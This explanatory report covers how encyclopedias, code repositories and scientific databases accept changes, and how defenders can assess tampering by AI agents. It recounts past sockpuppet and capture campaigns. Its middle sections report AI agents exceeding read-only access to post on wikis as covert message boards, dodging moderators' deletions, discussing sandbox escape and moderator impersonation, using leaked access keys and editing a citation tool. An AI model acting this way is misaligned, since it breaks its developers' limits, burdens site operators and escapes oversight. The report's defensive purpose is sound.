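# Defending encyclopedias, code repositories and scientific databases against large-scale tampering by AI

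## How encyclopedias, code repositories and scientific databases accept and record changes

A reference work is a shared body of knowledge that people rely on without rechecking it. Examples include Wikipedia, public code repositories that supply programmers with ready-made components, and scientific databases such as GenBank, the US National Center for Biotechnology Information's archive of DNA sequences. All of these accept changes from many outsiders and depend on far fewer people to check them. Tampering is a deliberate change meant to make a reference work false or unsafe while it still looks sound. A person once had to spend time on each such change, but AI agents can make them in bulk. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools (browsing, opening accounts, submitting edits) with little or no human review of each step. Defenders therefore need to know where a change enters,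 who reviews it and what record it leaves.

### Evidence that readers act on what they find

*Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (Thompson and Hanley, 2017) tested by experiment whether readers act on Wikipedia's content. Thompson and Hanley had doctoral students write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked. They posted a random half in January 2015, withheld the rest, and compared the wording of both groups with that of chemistry papers published about three to nine months later. They estimated that the papers moved towards the posted articles, relative to the withheld ones, by one meaningful word in 830, or nearly five words in an average paper of 3,900. This shift was very small in any one paper but appeared across hundreds of papers. It showed up in introductions, results and conclusions but not in methods sections, so chemists seem to have used the articles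 to frame their work and not to plan it, though nine months may be too short for a change of plan to reach print. A companion set of 45 econometrics articles drew too few readers to test the effect.

Wikipedia articles can also influence court judgments. In *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024) prepared summaries of 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions, matched them in pairs and posted one from each pair on Wikipedia. Posting raised later citations of a decision by 23 per cent across all courts, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p of about 0.07). In the High Court, which hears cases first and had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, the rise was 66 per cent and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two higher courts showed no detectable effect. Judgments also echoed the phrasing of the posted articles,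 even after the researchers removed direct quotations from the cases. This evidence is statistically weaker, but it suggests that someone was using the articles' commentary and not merely following a link to the ruling. The researchers had no access to the lawyers' filings, so they could not tell whether judges or lawyers were usually the ones using it.

*Wikipedia Matters* (Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues, 2017) found that adding text to Wikipedia articles about cities raised overnight visits by 9 per cent in the tourist season, mostly where the article had been short or incomplete.

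These experiments show that text by authors whom readers cannot identify reaches professional work within months. They do not measure how far a false statement would spread, because none of them planted falsehoods. During the Irish experiment, other Wikipedia editors made only minor copyediting and formatting changes to the posted articles.

### An edit to Wikipedia

An edit to a Wikipedia article usually goes live as soon as the editor saves it. According to Wikipedia's page on user access levels, anyone whom administrators have not blocked may edit most pages without logging in. Accounts gain further powers automatically, based on their age and number of edits rather than the editor's knowledge. On the English edition, an account reaches the first level after four days and ten edits, and can then create articles directly, rename them and edit pages that administrators have partly locked.

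On some Wikipedia pages, administrators have switched on "pending changes" protection, so readers keep seeing the last accepted version until a reviewer accepts a newcomer's edit. German Wikipedia uses a similar system for all its articles, while the English edition protects only some this way. According to Wikipedia's guidelines on reviewing pending changes, 8,201 reviewers and 822 administrators could review these edits on the English edition in February 2026, and the queue was empty. The same guidelines describe the review as a quick check for vandalism, copyright violations, breaches of the policy on living people and other obviously inappropriate content, so a reviewer who follows them fully can still accept a plausible but wrong number.

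No rule requires anyone to verify a particular edit after publication, so checking depends on who happens to look. Volunteers patrol a list of recent changes, editors watch pages they care about, and automated screening catches much of the crudest damage.

Wikipedia stores every past version of a page with its time and the account that made it. An editor who undoes a bad change adds a new version, and the bad one stays in the record. Only accounts with special rights can remove something from public view. Administrators can delete pages with up to 5,000 revisions, lock pages and block accounts, according to Wikipedia's page on them. They are volunteers vetted by other editors, and they do not work for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts the site. They can also hide a single past version, which other administrators can still read and restore. A smaller group, the oversighters,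 can "suppress" a version so that ordinary administrators cannot read it either. The page's public history still shows that the hidden version exists, according to Wikipedia's *Oversight/FAQ*.

### A change to public code

A code repository holds a program's source code and the history of changes to it. Most public projects keep both in Git, a tool for tracking versions, on a hosting site such as GitHub. Anyone may copy a public repository, change the copy, and ask the project to adopt the change, which GitHub calls a pull request. Unlike most Wikipedia edits, a pull request doesn't immediately change anything for users. Automated tests run on the proposed code. A maintainer, one of the few people with permission to write to the repository, reads the code, may ask for improvements, and merges it into the main version. Larger projects often require a second person's approval. Many small projects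 have only one maintainer, whose own changes nobody reviews.

Most users install a package, which a machine builds by combining the project's source code with the outside components it needs. A maintainer then releases the package, usually through a public registry from which other people's computers fetch it automatically. Changes that no reviewer of the source saw can enter the package during the build or the release. Build records address this gap by documenting how a package was made from its source.

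Git stores each change as a "commit" containing an author's name, a date, a message and a fingerprint of the commit before it. The contributor's computer supplies the name and date, and Git does not check them. Someone with the necessary permissions can overwrite a project's published history or delete the repository. But developers who downloaded the project earlier will normally still have the old history, which will not match the rewritten one.

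### A deposit in a scientific database

A laboratory that deposits a DNA sequence in GenBank also identifies the organism, the people responsible and the position of any genes. Software checks the format and looks for common faults, such as contamination from laboratory material or a supposed gene that does not translate into a protein. Staff review the deposit, without repeating the experiment, and issue an accession number, a permanent identifier that the laboratory prints in its paper. Staff at some other databases do more. Curators at Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the protein database UniProt, read the published literature and write the entries themselves.

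Correcting a GenBank record is slower than correcting a Wikipedia article. An outsider who spots a mistake can report it, but generally only the depositor can change the record, and some depositors have retired or no longer answer their mail. When a depositor corrects a sequence, the version suffix on the accession number rises, for example from .1 to .2, and the earlier version stays available. Database staff can remove a record from search results while leaving it reachable by its accession number or, more rarely, withdraw it altogether.

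### Three routes for tampering

Suppose someone wants an encyclopedia to give 400 milligrams as the safe daily limit for a drug whose real limit is 40.

The most obvious way to tamper with these resources is the contribution route, in which an attacker submits a change as any contributor would. To falsify a drug dose in an encyclopedia, for example, the attacker can open an account, change the number and add a dull edit summary such as "updated dose". An attacker can also submit a pull request with a concealed weakness to a code repository, or a fabricated sequence to a scientific database through the normal deposit form.

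An attacker can also tamper with an encyclopedia through its sources. The attacker places a sham article containing the false 400-milligram figure in a journal that prints anything for a fee, then waits for an honest editor to find the article, believe it and cite it in the encyclopedia.

In the storage route, the attacker steals the password of somebody who runs the servers and changes the number directly in the stored data, so no edit appears in the article's history. Wikipedia's system administrators, who have access to the servers, are a greater danger here than its volunteer administrators, a separate group whose powers to hide and delete leave entries that others can see.

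### Error, vandalism and careless AI text

The wrong dose could also get into the article without an attacker. An editor might make an error, such as misreading a table. Vandalism is open damage, such as an insult in place of the dose, and most readers recognise it on sight. The effects of careless AI text are closer to those of tampering. An editor who means to help might ask a language model for a paragraph on the drug and paste in the answer unchecked, perhaps with references that do not support it.

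Wikipedia's editors have made rules to deal with this last problem. On 20 March 2026, the English edition prohibited the use of language models to write or rewrite article content, because such text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies" (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). Editors may still use a model's suggestions for polishing their own prose, provided a human reviews them and the model adds no content of its own (Adair, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026). German Wikipedia had already voted for a broader ban (heise online, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*). The English ban was still in force in October (IBTimes UK, *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, 2026). Such rules give volunteers grounds for removing bad text quickly, but they do little against tampering, because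 an attacker will not admit to using a model and changing a figure from 40 to 400 requires no generated prose.

A single edit rarely reveals its author's intent. An editor who finds a wrong dose will correct it whether it was a typing mistake or planted, but a planted figure is also a reason to check everything else the same account has edited.

### Hashes, signatures and other records of change

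A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns data of any length into 64 characters. The hash of a file containing only the digit 1 begins 6b86b273. If the digit is changed to 2, the hash begins d4735e3a. Nobody has published a practical way to alter a file and keep its SHA-256 hash, so anyone who recorded the hash last year can compute it again today to check whether the file has changed, even by one character. The comparison does not reveal which character changed or who changed it. The old hash must also be kept somewhere safe, because an intruder who can rewrite both the file and the hash stored beside it can make them match. Transparency logs, which are public lists built so that outsiders can detect removed or altered entries, guard against this.

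To create a digital signature, the signer uses a secret key to compute it from the data. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the secret key was used to sign exactly this data. A thief who has copied the secret key can produce equally valid signatures, so a valid signature does not prove which person signed.

A work's version history stores all its past states, with the author and time of each change. Provenance is a broader record of where a piece of data came from, who changed it and how. For a DNA sequence, it might include the tissue sample, the sequencing machine and the software that assembled the result. Wikipedia's version history shows which account made an edit, but not who was using the account or where that person found the information.

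A snapshot is an archive's copy of a page or dataset at one point in time. It is useful partly because the people who control the original do not control the copy. The Internet Archive's April 2022 copy of Wikipedia's page on administrators gives their number as 1,050, compared with 822 in February 2026. The snapshot is evidence only of what the page displayed when it was copied.

### Unaltered and true

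A matching hash shows that a record is unaltered, but not that it is true. For example, a laboratory might mix up two samples and deposit the DNA of one species under the name of another. If the depositor signs the file and the database stores it unchanged, its hash will still match the original ten years later, even though the species name is wrong. When the laboratory finally corrects the name, the hash changes because the record has been altered, although it is now more accurate.

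The difference determines which defences work against which route. Comparing hashes with a safely kept list can expose tampering through the storage route, because the stored data no longer match what contributors submitted. This check does not detect tampering through the contribution route, because the false dose went in through the normal process and the version history contains it just as it contains the correct one. With the source route, even a reader who follows the citation will find a published article with the same 400 milligrams in it. To catch tampering through the contribution or source route, someone has to compare the figure with evidence that the attacker did not supply.

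## Working out what AI agents make easier for an attacker

Checking an entry against independent evidence takes time, and nobody can do it for every entry in a large reference work, so defenders have to choose which attacks to spend that time on. A threat assessment gives the reasons for that choice by describing, for each attack, the attacker's aim, the route, the access needed, the chance that somebody notices, and the resources the attempt takes.

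AI agents mainly reduce the time and effort an attack takes. It helps to write each assessment twice, first for a person working by hand and then for the same person with several hundred agents. If the threat looks much worse in the second version, the existing defence probably relied on attackers running out of time or patience.

### Writing a threat assessment

The attacker's aim comes first because it determines which entries are at risk and how long a false one must last. Someone promoting a food supplement wants flattering text to stay up for years. Someone trying to discredit a politician may need only the last few days before an election. An attacker who wants to confuse readers can succeed even if editors remove every false entry, as long as contradictory changes arrive fast enough that people stop trusting the work. A weakness inserted into code has to last until a maintainer releases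 the package and people install it.

Different people guard each route, so an assessment should cover one route at a time. Volunteers who patrol recent edits may catch an attack through the contribution route, but they will not see an intruder change the stored data. The assessor writes down the least access the attacker needs, which may be none, a new account, an account with special rights or a stolen password.

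The chance of detection is hard to estimate and easy to exaggerate. It helps to name who would notice the tampering and what would alert them. A pharmacist who watches the drug's page and knows the usual dose makes detection much more likely, while thousands of other editors add very little if none of them opens the page. The attacker's cost includes time, money and whatever they lose if caught, such as an account that took two years to build up.

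The table applies the method to three invented attacks.

| | Wrong drug dose in an encyclopedia | False claim for a supplement, planted in a journal | Weakness in a released software package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Discredit the drug | Promote the supplement | Insert a weakness |
| Route | Contribution | Source | Storage |
| Access | None, or a new account | None to the encyclopedia, but a journal must print the article | A maintainer's password for the package registry |
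| Chance of detection | Good if someone who knows the dose watches the page, otherwise poor | Poor if editors check only that the article exists | Good if someone compares the package with its source code, otherwise poor |
| Cost by hand | Minutes per edit | Weeks of writing, plus the journal's fee | Finding or stealing the password |
| What agents change | The attacker can repeat the edit across many articles and languages | Writing takes minutes, but the fee and the wait remain | The search for exposed passwords goes faster |

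When deciding what to work on first, defenders should consider how much harm an attack could do as well as how easy it is. A single bad release of a package that runs in hospitals may deserve more effort than a hundred false figures in articles that hardly anyone reads.

### Costs that AI lowers

An attacker who wanted to plant the same claim in Polish, Thai and Swahili once needed people who could write in each language. A language model can now write the text, in a style close to the surrounding article's. This matters most for the smaller language editions of Wikipedia, where a handful of regular editors may look after tens of thousands of articles.

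A model can also attach a real and relevant source to a statement that the source does not support. Wiki Education, a US charity that runs courses in which newcomers write for Wikipedia, met this problem among people who meant well. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports 1,406 alerts from Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text, in the second half of 2025. Of these, 314 (22 per cent) concerned live articles, and most of the rest came from practice exercises. Most of the edits that staff reverted had looked acceptable on a quick reading, and staff found the faults only when they tried to verify the text. An attacker can use a model to make edits that are just as hard to catch, and can also choose which statements to falsify.

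Running many sockpuppets, accounts that one person or agent presents as separate people, used to require a good memory. Someone with twenty of them had to remember which one claimed to be a retired nurse and keep twenty writing styles distinct. An agent can keep notes on each account and consult them before every edit. It can also work through the night and politely answer a reviewer's objections for as long as the reviewer is willing to continue.

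### Costs that AI does not lower

An AI agent cannot shorten the four days that a new English Wikipedia account must wait for the first level of trust. But 400 accounts can wait out the same four days at once, so a short waiting period does little against an attacker who plans ahead. Longer editing histories are harder to produce in bulk, because each account leaves months of edits for other people to read.

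An attacker usually needs other people to grant trusted rights, such as permission to approve changes. An agent can do months of useful work to try to earn these rights, but a careful project can also ask for things that text alone can't provide, like a meeting or a colleague who will vouch for the applicant.

Independent sources are even harder to fake. A model can write ten sham papers in an afternoon, all reporting the same false dose, but it cannot make a respected journal accept them or an unconnected hospital record the same result. Asking for a second source therefore protects editors only if they check that the two sources are independent, because one attacker may have written both.

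The price of an account matters because reusing an account puts all its edits at risk when one is caught. Suppose an attacker makes 400 subtle false edits and patrollers have a 20 per cent chance of catching each one. On average, 320 survive. Now suppose the edits came from 40 accounts with ten edits each, and that editors who catch one false edit undo everything else from the same account. An account escapes only if all ten of its edits pass, which has a probability of 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent. Roughly four accounts and 43 false edits survive. Following up each catch removes most of the false edits that patrollers missed, even though their chance of spotting each one is still 20 per cent.

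The attacker can get back to 320 by using 400 accounts for one false edit each. A defender wants accounts to be as hard to obtain as possible, and wants to recognise when several belong to the same attacker. The calculation assumes that each catch is independent. The events of 2026 suggest that agents often write alike, and when they do, the calculation overstates the attacker's success.

### Thousands of agent posts on a dormant wiki

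The largest documented case of agents writing to a wiki took place on DseWiki, a German-language site about programming. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, traced a large number of new posts there to agents that appeared to be internal OpenAI systems. The agents were working on questions that required them to look things up on the web. OpenAI had meant them only to read the web, but they managed to post on the wiki and used it to share answers with one another.

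According to tbreak, the agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, and their activity rose sharply in June. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that they signed their posts with 3,700 different names over about six weeks. They averaged fewer than five posts per name, so blocking one name at a time would have achieved almost nothing.

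Published totals for the episode range from 15,000 to 18,000, mostly because they count different things. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that the researchers found about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined, of which roughly 17,000 were suspected agent edits on DseWiki. The lower figure comes from Reuters, which reported "more than 15,000" edits, and this is consistent with the researchers' count. The best estimate for the wiki itself is 17,000.

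Several kinds of evidence pointed to OpenAI. About half the accounts had names referring to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5 per cent of the suspected edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither fact would be enough to identify OpenAI on its own, because anyone can choose a name and Azure has many customers. The researchers also found related traffic from the service that ChatGPT uses to fetch web pages. OpenAI's later acknowledgement removed most of the remaining doubt.

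The agents kept going after DseWiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. Another post noted the order of the deletions, and agents also discussed ways to impersonate the moderators. Agents can therefore see a defender's clean-up as it happens and may adapt to it within hours.

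The wiki's moderators saw that something was wrong and deleted many of the posts in June, so SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* cannot be quite right in describing the activity as unnoticed for three months. Working out what the posts were took much longer. Outside researchers found them only in late August and published their findings on 4 September, after rebuilding deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI may have known sooner. The posts stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses tied to the company, and the researchers took this as a sign that staff had found the activity and shut it down.

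OpenAI first said that it could not "meaningfully respond to claims on a report we have not reviewed" and disputed that the activity amounted to hacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. On 5 September the company acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, Reuters reported in *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It classed the episode as misalignment, meaning that a model had failed to follow its developers' intentions. It contrasted this with a July break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which it had disclosed as a security incident because it affected the security of other parties. OpenAI also promised a framework for reporting misalignment in future. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to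 keep quiet about the wiki, and OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

DseWiki is good evidence that agents can produce a great volume of edits and persist against a moderator, but much weaker evidence about tampering. The edits were messages in which agents shared answers and advice, not attempts to make readers believe something false about programming. Business Today (2026) reports that some messages discussed tampering with the site itself, but the purpose was to keep the message board running. The wiki was also nearly abandoned, with 20 edits in ten years, so a simple alarm for unusual volume would have gone off on the first day. English Wikipedia receives well over 100,000 edits a day, and 400 more would not stand out by number alone.

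The episode also led to a false date in a reference work, though no attacker put it there. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public database of AI incidents with summaries written by AI. Its entry *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the events in spring 2024, two years too early. The mistake comes from careless AI writing, but it misleads readers who rely on the date as much as tampering would.

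### Traces of the agents on other sites

Within days of the DseWiki report, other people found similar posts elsewhere. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups. Their counts differed, with Andrew Yoon of the Californian charity CivAI counting 18 new sites and Von Arx's group 23, but all who spoke to the reporters agreed there were more than ten. The sites included small wikis, text-storage pages and link shorteners run by two universities. The reporters could not verify every claim. They described the behavior as falling short of hacking and "in some ways closer to spam".

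Most of the finds were small. A wiki built by a high-school chemistry teacher received close to 30 edits between May and July (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* adds that many sites had only a handful of posts, that much of the evidence lacked independent confirmation, and that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. OpenAI did not tell Satter and Seetharaman how many sites its agents had used, but said its ongoing review had found nothing else as serious or as large as the Hugging Face break-in.

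The search methods are useful to anyone defending a reference work. Investigators searched other sites for odd names and strings of text they had found on DseWiki. They also looked for activity around the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had his own AI agent search for matches to the DseWiki data, and he was sharing new sites within a few hours. Agents working on the same task had left similar traces in many places, so people could connect accounts that no single site could have connected from its own records. A deliberate attacker would try harder to vary the text, so this method would probably find fewer of the attacker's accounts.

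The agents also looked for access keys, the digital passcodes that let software use an online service. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found that they had searched the open web for keys people had left exposed and used them to download crime statistics from an FBI site, though the statistics were already public. The same kind of search could find the key a maintainer uses to release a package, which would let an attacker use the storage route without breaking in.

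The people who ran the sites did the cleanup. DseWiki's operator spent hours removing posts, according to Helmut Leitner, a retired developer in Austria who hosts six of the affected wikis. Leitner said in September that OpenAI had not been in touch.

### What Wikimedia found on its own sites

These reports prompted the Wikimedia Foundation to check its own platforms. In a statement of 5 October 2026, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the foundation attributed three kinds of activity to agents it believed OpenAI was running.

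Some of the agents had edited Wikimedia's wikis. Almost all of these edits were tests on "sandbox" practice pages, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. The agents did save the edits, according to the foundation, although Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, describes them as "not published", which could suggest that somebody had stopped them. Wikipedia allows automated editing if the operator discloses it and the community approves, but nobody had asked for approval.

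A few more worrying edits changed the settings of a tool that helps editors format citations. The foundation thought these were "potentially malicious" attempts to make the tool fetch data from other sites. Agents also tried and failed to misuse a note-taking service that Wikimedia hosts. An assessment that covers only articles would miss targets like these, even though a change to a citation tool can affect many pages at once.

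The third kind of activity was large-scale reading. Agents made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the search service for Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of structured facts. The foundation said that this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the service in May. An outage can keep volunteers from checking entries, though it does not falsify them.

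Wikimedia found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data, or that agents had used its sites to coordinate. OpenAI replied that it was working with the foundation to analyse the activity, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026).

*Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, was also concerned about "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". Wikimedia has security staff and detailed logs, yet it started this investigation only after reading about other people's sites. Attribution is expensive even for the company that runs the agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has put the cost of searching 50 petabytes of its own records for unintended activity at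 more than $500,000 a day, which a small scientific database could not afford for even an hour.

### An agent that wrote encyclopedia articles

An earlier case involved ordinary articles. In March 2026, the same month English Wikipedia banned AI-written article text, its volunteers identified the account TomWikiAssist as an unapproved bot and blocked it indefinitely. The account belonged to an AI agent run by Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, according to Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*. Blocking the account worked, but one editor's attempt to halt the agent with text meant to trigger a refusal in Claude, Anthropic's language model, had failed.

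The agent then published blog posts complaining about the decision. In one, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it listed articles it had written on subjects including Constitutional AI, a method of training language models, and claimed that its edits "cited verifiable sources". Jacobs called the block an overreaction. He also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, which Gizmodo took as a reason to doubt that the protest was the agent's own idea.

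Neither Jacobs nor the agent seems to have meant to mislead anyone, so the case counts as careless or unapproved AI text. But it shows that one agent can choose subjects, write whole articles and attach references with little supervision. Volunteers noticed the entries because they looked machine-written. They would not have that clue if an attacker changed a single number.

### Whether agents have corrupted a major reference work

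None of these investigations found an agent slipping a believable falsehood into a major encyclopedia or scientific database. But in July 2026, a Claude model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute reported no harm.

Wikimedia's investigation is the closest thing to a systematic check of a major encyclopedia, but its scope was narrow. It concentrated on agents run by OpenAI, many of which had made little effort elsewhere to hide who they were. An attacker using agents to falsify drug doses would give the accounts ordinary names, avoid the sandbox, and make edits that look like the thousands of other small corrections that arrive every day. The findings are therefore reassuring about the agents Wikimedia looked for but provide very little evidence about a careful attacker. The foundation itself named "misleading edits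 at scale" as something that agents might do.

### How much checking a flood of entries requires

Even harmless entries use up reviewers' time. DseWiki's 17,000 edits over six weeks come to about 400 a day. If a reference work received 400 new entries a day and a reviewer spent three minutes on each, checking them would take 20 hours a day, or two hours each for ten volunteers. Three minutes is enough to read a short entry and glance at its source. If a proper comparison with the source takes 15 minutes, the daily total rises to 100 hours.

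Suppose 20 of the 400 entries are false. Reviewers who spend three minutes on each entry will need an hour, on average, to find each false one, even if they never miss any. Many volunteers would give up after a few weeks of this, which might satisfy an attacker who wants to cause confusion.

Checking a random sample takes much less time. A sample of 40 entries takes two hours to check and has about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20 false ones. On average it will include only two, which leaves 18 in place, but from two the reviewers can tell that something is wrong and which accounts to look at next.

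## Recognising the methods of past manipulation campaigns

Reviewers who find two planted edits in a sample of 40 need to work out what kind of campaign produced them, because that determines where to look next. Tracing twenty accounts that work for one client takes a different search from tracing the edits of a single author who has spent ten years inventing Russian history. Past campaigns on Wikipedia have used four main methods: networks of paid sockpuppets, capture of a small edition's administrators, a body of invented facts spread over many articles, and planted sources. All the campaigns described here began before AI agents existed, and several lasted a decade or more.

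### Networks of paid sockpuppets

In August 2015, administrators of English Wikipedia blocked 381 accounts that appeared to belong to a single business. Editors named the case Orangemoody, after the first account they found. *Wikipedia Blocks 381 User Accounts For Dishonest Editing* (Price, 2015) reports that they also deleted 210 articles, most of them promotional pieces about companies, businesspeople and artists.

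The scheme exploited Wikipedia's process for reviewing new articles. Newcomers can submit a draft for experienced editors to accept or decline, and anyone can read the declined drafts. Slate's *Wikipedia bans 318 accounts for doing clandestine brand promotion* (2015), whose headline misstates the total of 381, describes how the sockpuppets searched these drafts for potential clients and offered to make the edits for a fee. Some posed as administrators. After being paid, the sockpuppets asked for more money to maintain and defend the article, in one confirmed case $30 a month. The accounts had earlier made small, harmless edits to earn the first level of automatic trust.

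Investigators linked the accounts mainly by the similarity of their edits. A few trusted volunteers also used CheckUser, a tool that shows the internet addresses and devices behind an account. According to Wikipedia's page on dealing with sockpuppets, a match shows that two accounts shared an address and a device but does not prove that one person ran both. The investigators traced activity from April to August 2015 and suspected that the business was older. Wikipedia keeps CheckUser data for only about three months, so the records ran out around April.

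Smaller networks leave less evidence to compare. In *Paid editing with political connections*, Smallbones (2020) traced twelve sockpuppets to a firm that had worked on articles about Russian and Ukrainian oligarchs and had also worked for a charity caught up in an ethics investigation of Canada's prime minister. Smallbones thought the firm would probably not have been identified without two minor editing mistakes.

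Paid editors can also make changes so slight that a reviewer reading them one at a time would have little reason to object. In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ), a British non-profit newsroom, published *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires*, an account of edits made for the public relations firm Portland Communications. Six former employees told the reporters that Qatar had asked Portland to make criticism less prominent on the country's Wikipedia page. Editors had caught Portland before, so this time it allegedly hired a middleman. The reporters compared versions of the pages and found that someone had qualified negative coverage or buried it under more flattering material. Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages* dates the alleged edits to between 2016 and 2024. Portland did not respond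 to TBIJ, but it has denied having a relationship with the consultancy that allegedly made many of them. The exposure depended on former employees who were willing to talk.

The largest manipulation campaign exposed recently was for self-promotion, and nobody has shown that anyone was paid. In *The article in the most languages*, Grnrchst (2025) investigated why David Woodard, a fairly obscure American artist, had articles in 335 language editions of Wikipedia, more than any country. Established editors acting independently had created only six of them. A network of up to 200 accounts and a larger number of disguised internet addresses had created the rest over about a decade. Grnrchst inferred that Woodard or someone close to him ran the network. A later sockpuppet investigation confirmed the links between the main accounts.

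The network changed its methods when people noticed it. One account, Swmmng, created articles in at least 92 languages between August 2017 and March 2019, probably by machine translation. On 11 March 2019 another editor sent Swmmng a message asking about them, and the new articles stopped almost at once. They resumed two years later, and from December 2021 a different account created each one. These 183 accounts all behaved in nearly the same way. Each put a single picture on its user page, made dozens of minor edits, created the Woodard article, made about a dozen more minor edits and disappeared.

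Editors on any single language edition could not easily have spotted this pattern, because they saw only one new editor and one short article. The number of languages eventually became odd enough to attract attention. Grnrchst then went through all 335 articles and traced small details, such as the sudden appearance of Woodard's middle name in dozens of them. Within about a month of the full report in June 2025, volunteers had cut the number of articles to 20.

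Software can help with this kind of comparison by finding accounts that make similar edits. *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, grouped 1,988 editors of 49 English Wikipedia pages about Ukraine by the similarity of their edits. It reports that the method was good at finding accounts that made very similar changes, but did not reliably separate legitimate editors from illegitimate ones. Most of the 176 groups reflected work on the same page or topic. A match is therefore a reason to read the accounts' edits, but not enough to justify blocking them.

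### Capture of a small edition's administrators

Sockpuppets have to get past a Wikipedia edition's administrators, but in the Croatian edition some administrators were running the campaign themselves. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) describes how a group led by an administrator, Kubura, inserted disinformation, used sockpuppets and cracked down on editors who objected. The group's articles played down UN convictions of Croatians for war crimes in the 1990s and favoured the Independent State of Croatia, a Nazi puppet state of the Second World War.

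The campaign was poorly hidden. Editors complained from about 2007, news stories appeared from 2010, and in 2013 volunteers opened a formal discussion on Meta, the site where Wikimedia's projects discuss shared matters. Volunteers from across the projects banned Kubura in November 2020, some 13 years after the first complaints. Outside readers could see that the articles were slanted, but the people with the power to correct them locally were responsible for the slant.

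The Wikimedia Foundation then commissioned an assessment from an anonymous outside expert and published it in June 2021. The expert concluded that an organised, ideologically aligned group had captured the edition, and traced part of the problem to the splitting of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia, which began in 2003. Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can largely understand one another, but separate editions let editors sort themselves by political outlook. This left each new edition with fewer people, with less varied views, to elect or resist its administrators. The expert recommended that the sister editions choose administrators jointly and consider reuniting, and warned that the banned administrators might return under new names. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, admitted to Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood some of these risks.

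The split cannot be the whole explanation, because it also produced the sister editions. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares the editions and attributes the difference largely to their governance. The Croatian edition was a valuable target for nationalists, had been slow to open its administration to newcomers, and relied more on personal ties than on formal rules. A defender can check the last two conditions before any false article appears, for example by counting the administrators appointed in the past three years and looking at who voted for them.

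The Serbian edition may have been captured after all. On 30 March 2026 the Foundation banned at least six Serbian Wikipedia editors, several of them administrators, from all Wikimedia projects. In *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) wrote that long-running complaints about nationalist bias had probably influenced the decision. But the Foundation gave no public explanation, and an experienced Serbian editor told them that the six did not seem to be connected and included both supporters and opponents of the government. The bans alone are therefore weak evidence of capture. A clearer reason for concern is that the edition had only ten active administrators for more than 704,000 articles.

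During a dispute over articles on Chinese Wikipedia, editors also came under pressure. In September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven users and removed the rights of twelve administrators from mainland China after investigating what it called infiltration. Global Voices' *Behind Chinese Wikipedia user ban* (2021) links the case to a long fight between mainland and Hong Kong editors over articles such as those on the 2019 protests, and describes threats and canvassing in elections for administrators. In a mainland editors' chat group, some participants had discussed reporting Hong Kong editors to the national security police. Such a threat can drive away a knowledgeable reviewer without leaving a trace in an article's history, so editors need a private way to report it.

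### One author inventing a consistent false world

An attacker does not need power over other editors if no other editor knows the subject. For about ten years, an editor using the name Zhemao wrote invented medieval Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia. Zhemao created more than 200 articles, contributed to hundreds of others, and used several additional accounts. The articles described wars, princes and the entirely invented history of a great silver mine at Kashin, with details as fine as the composition of the soil.

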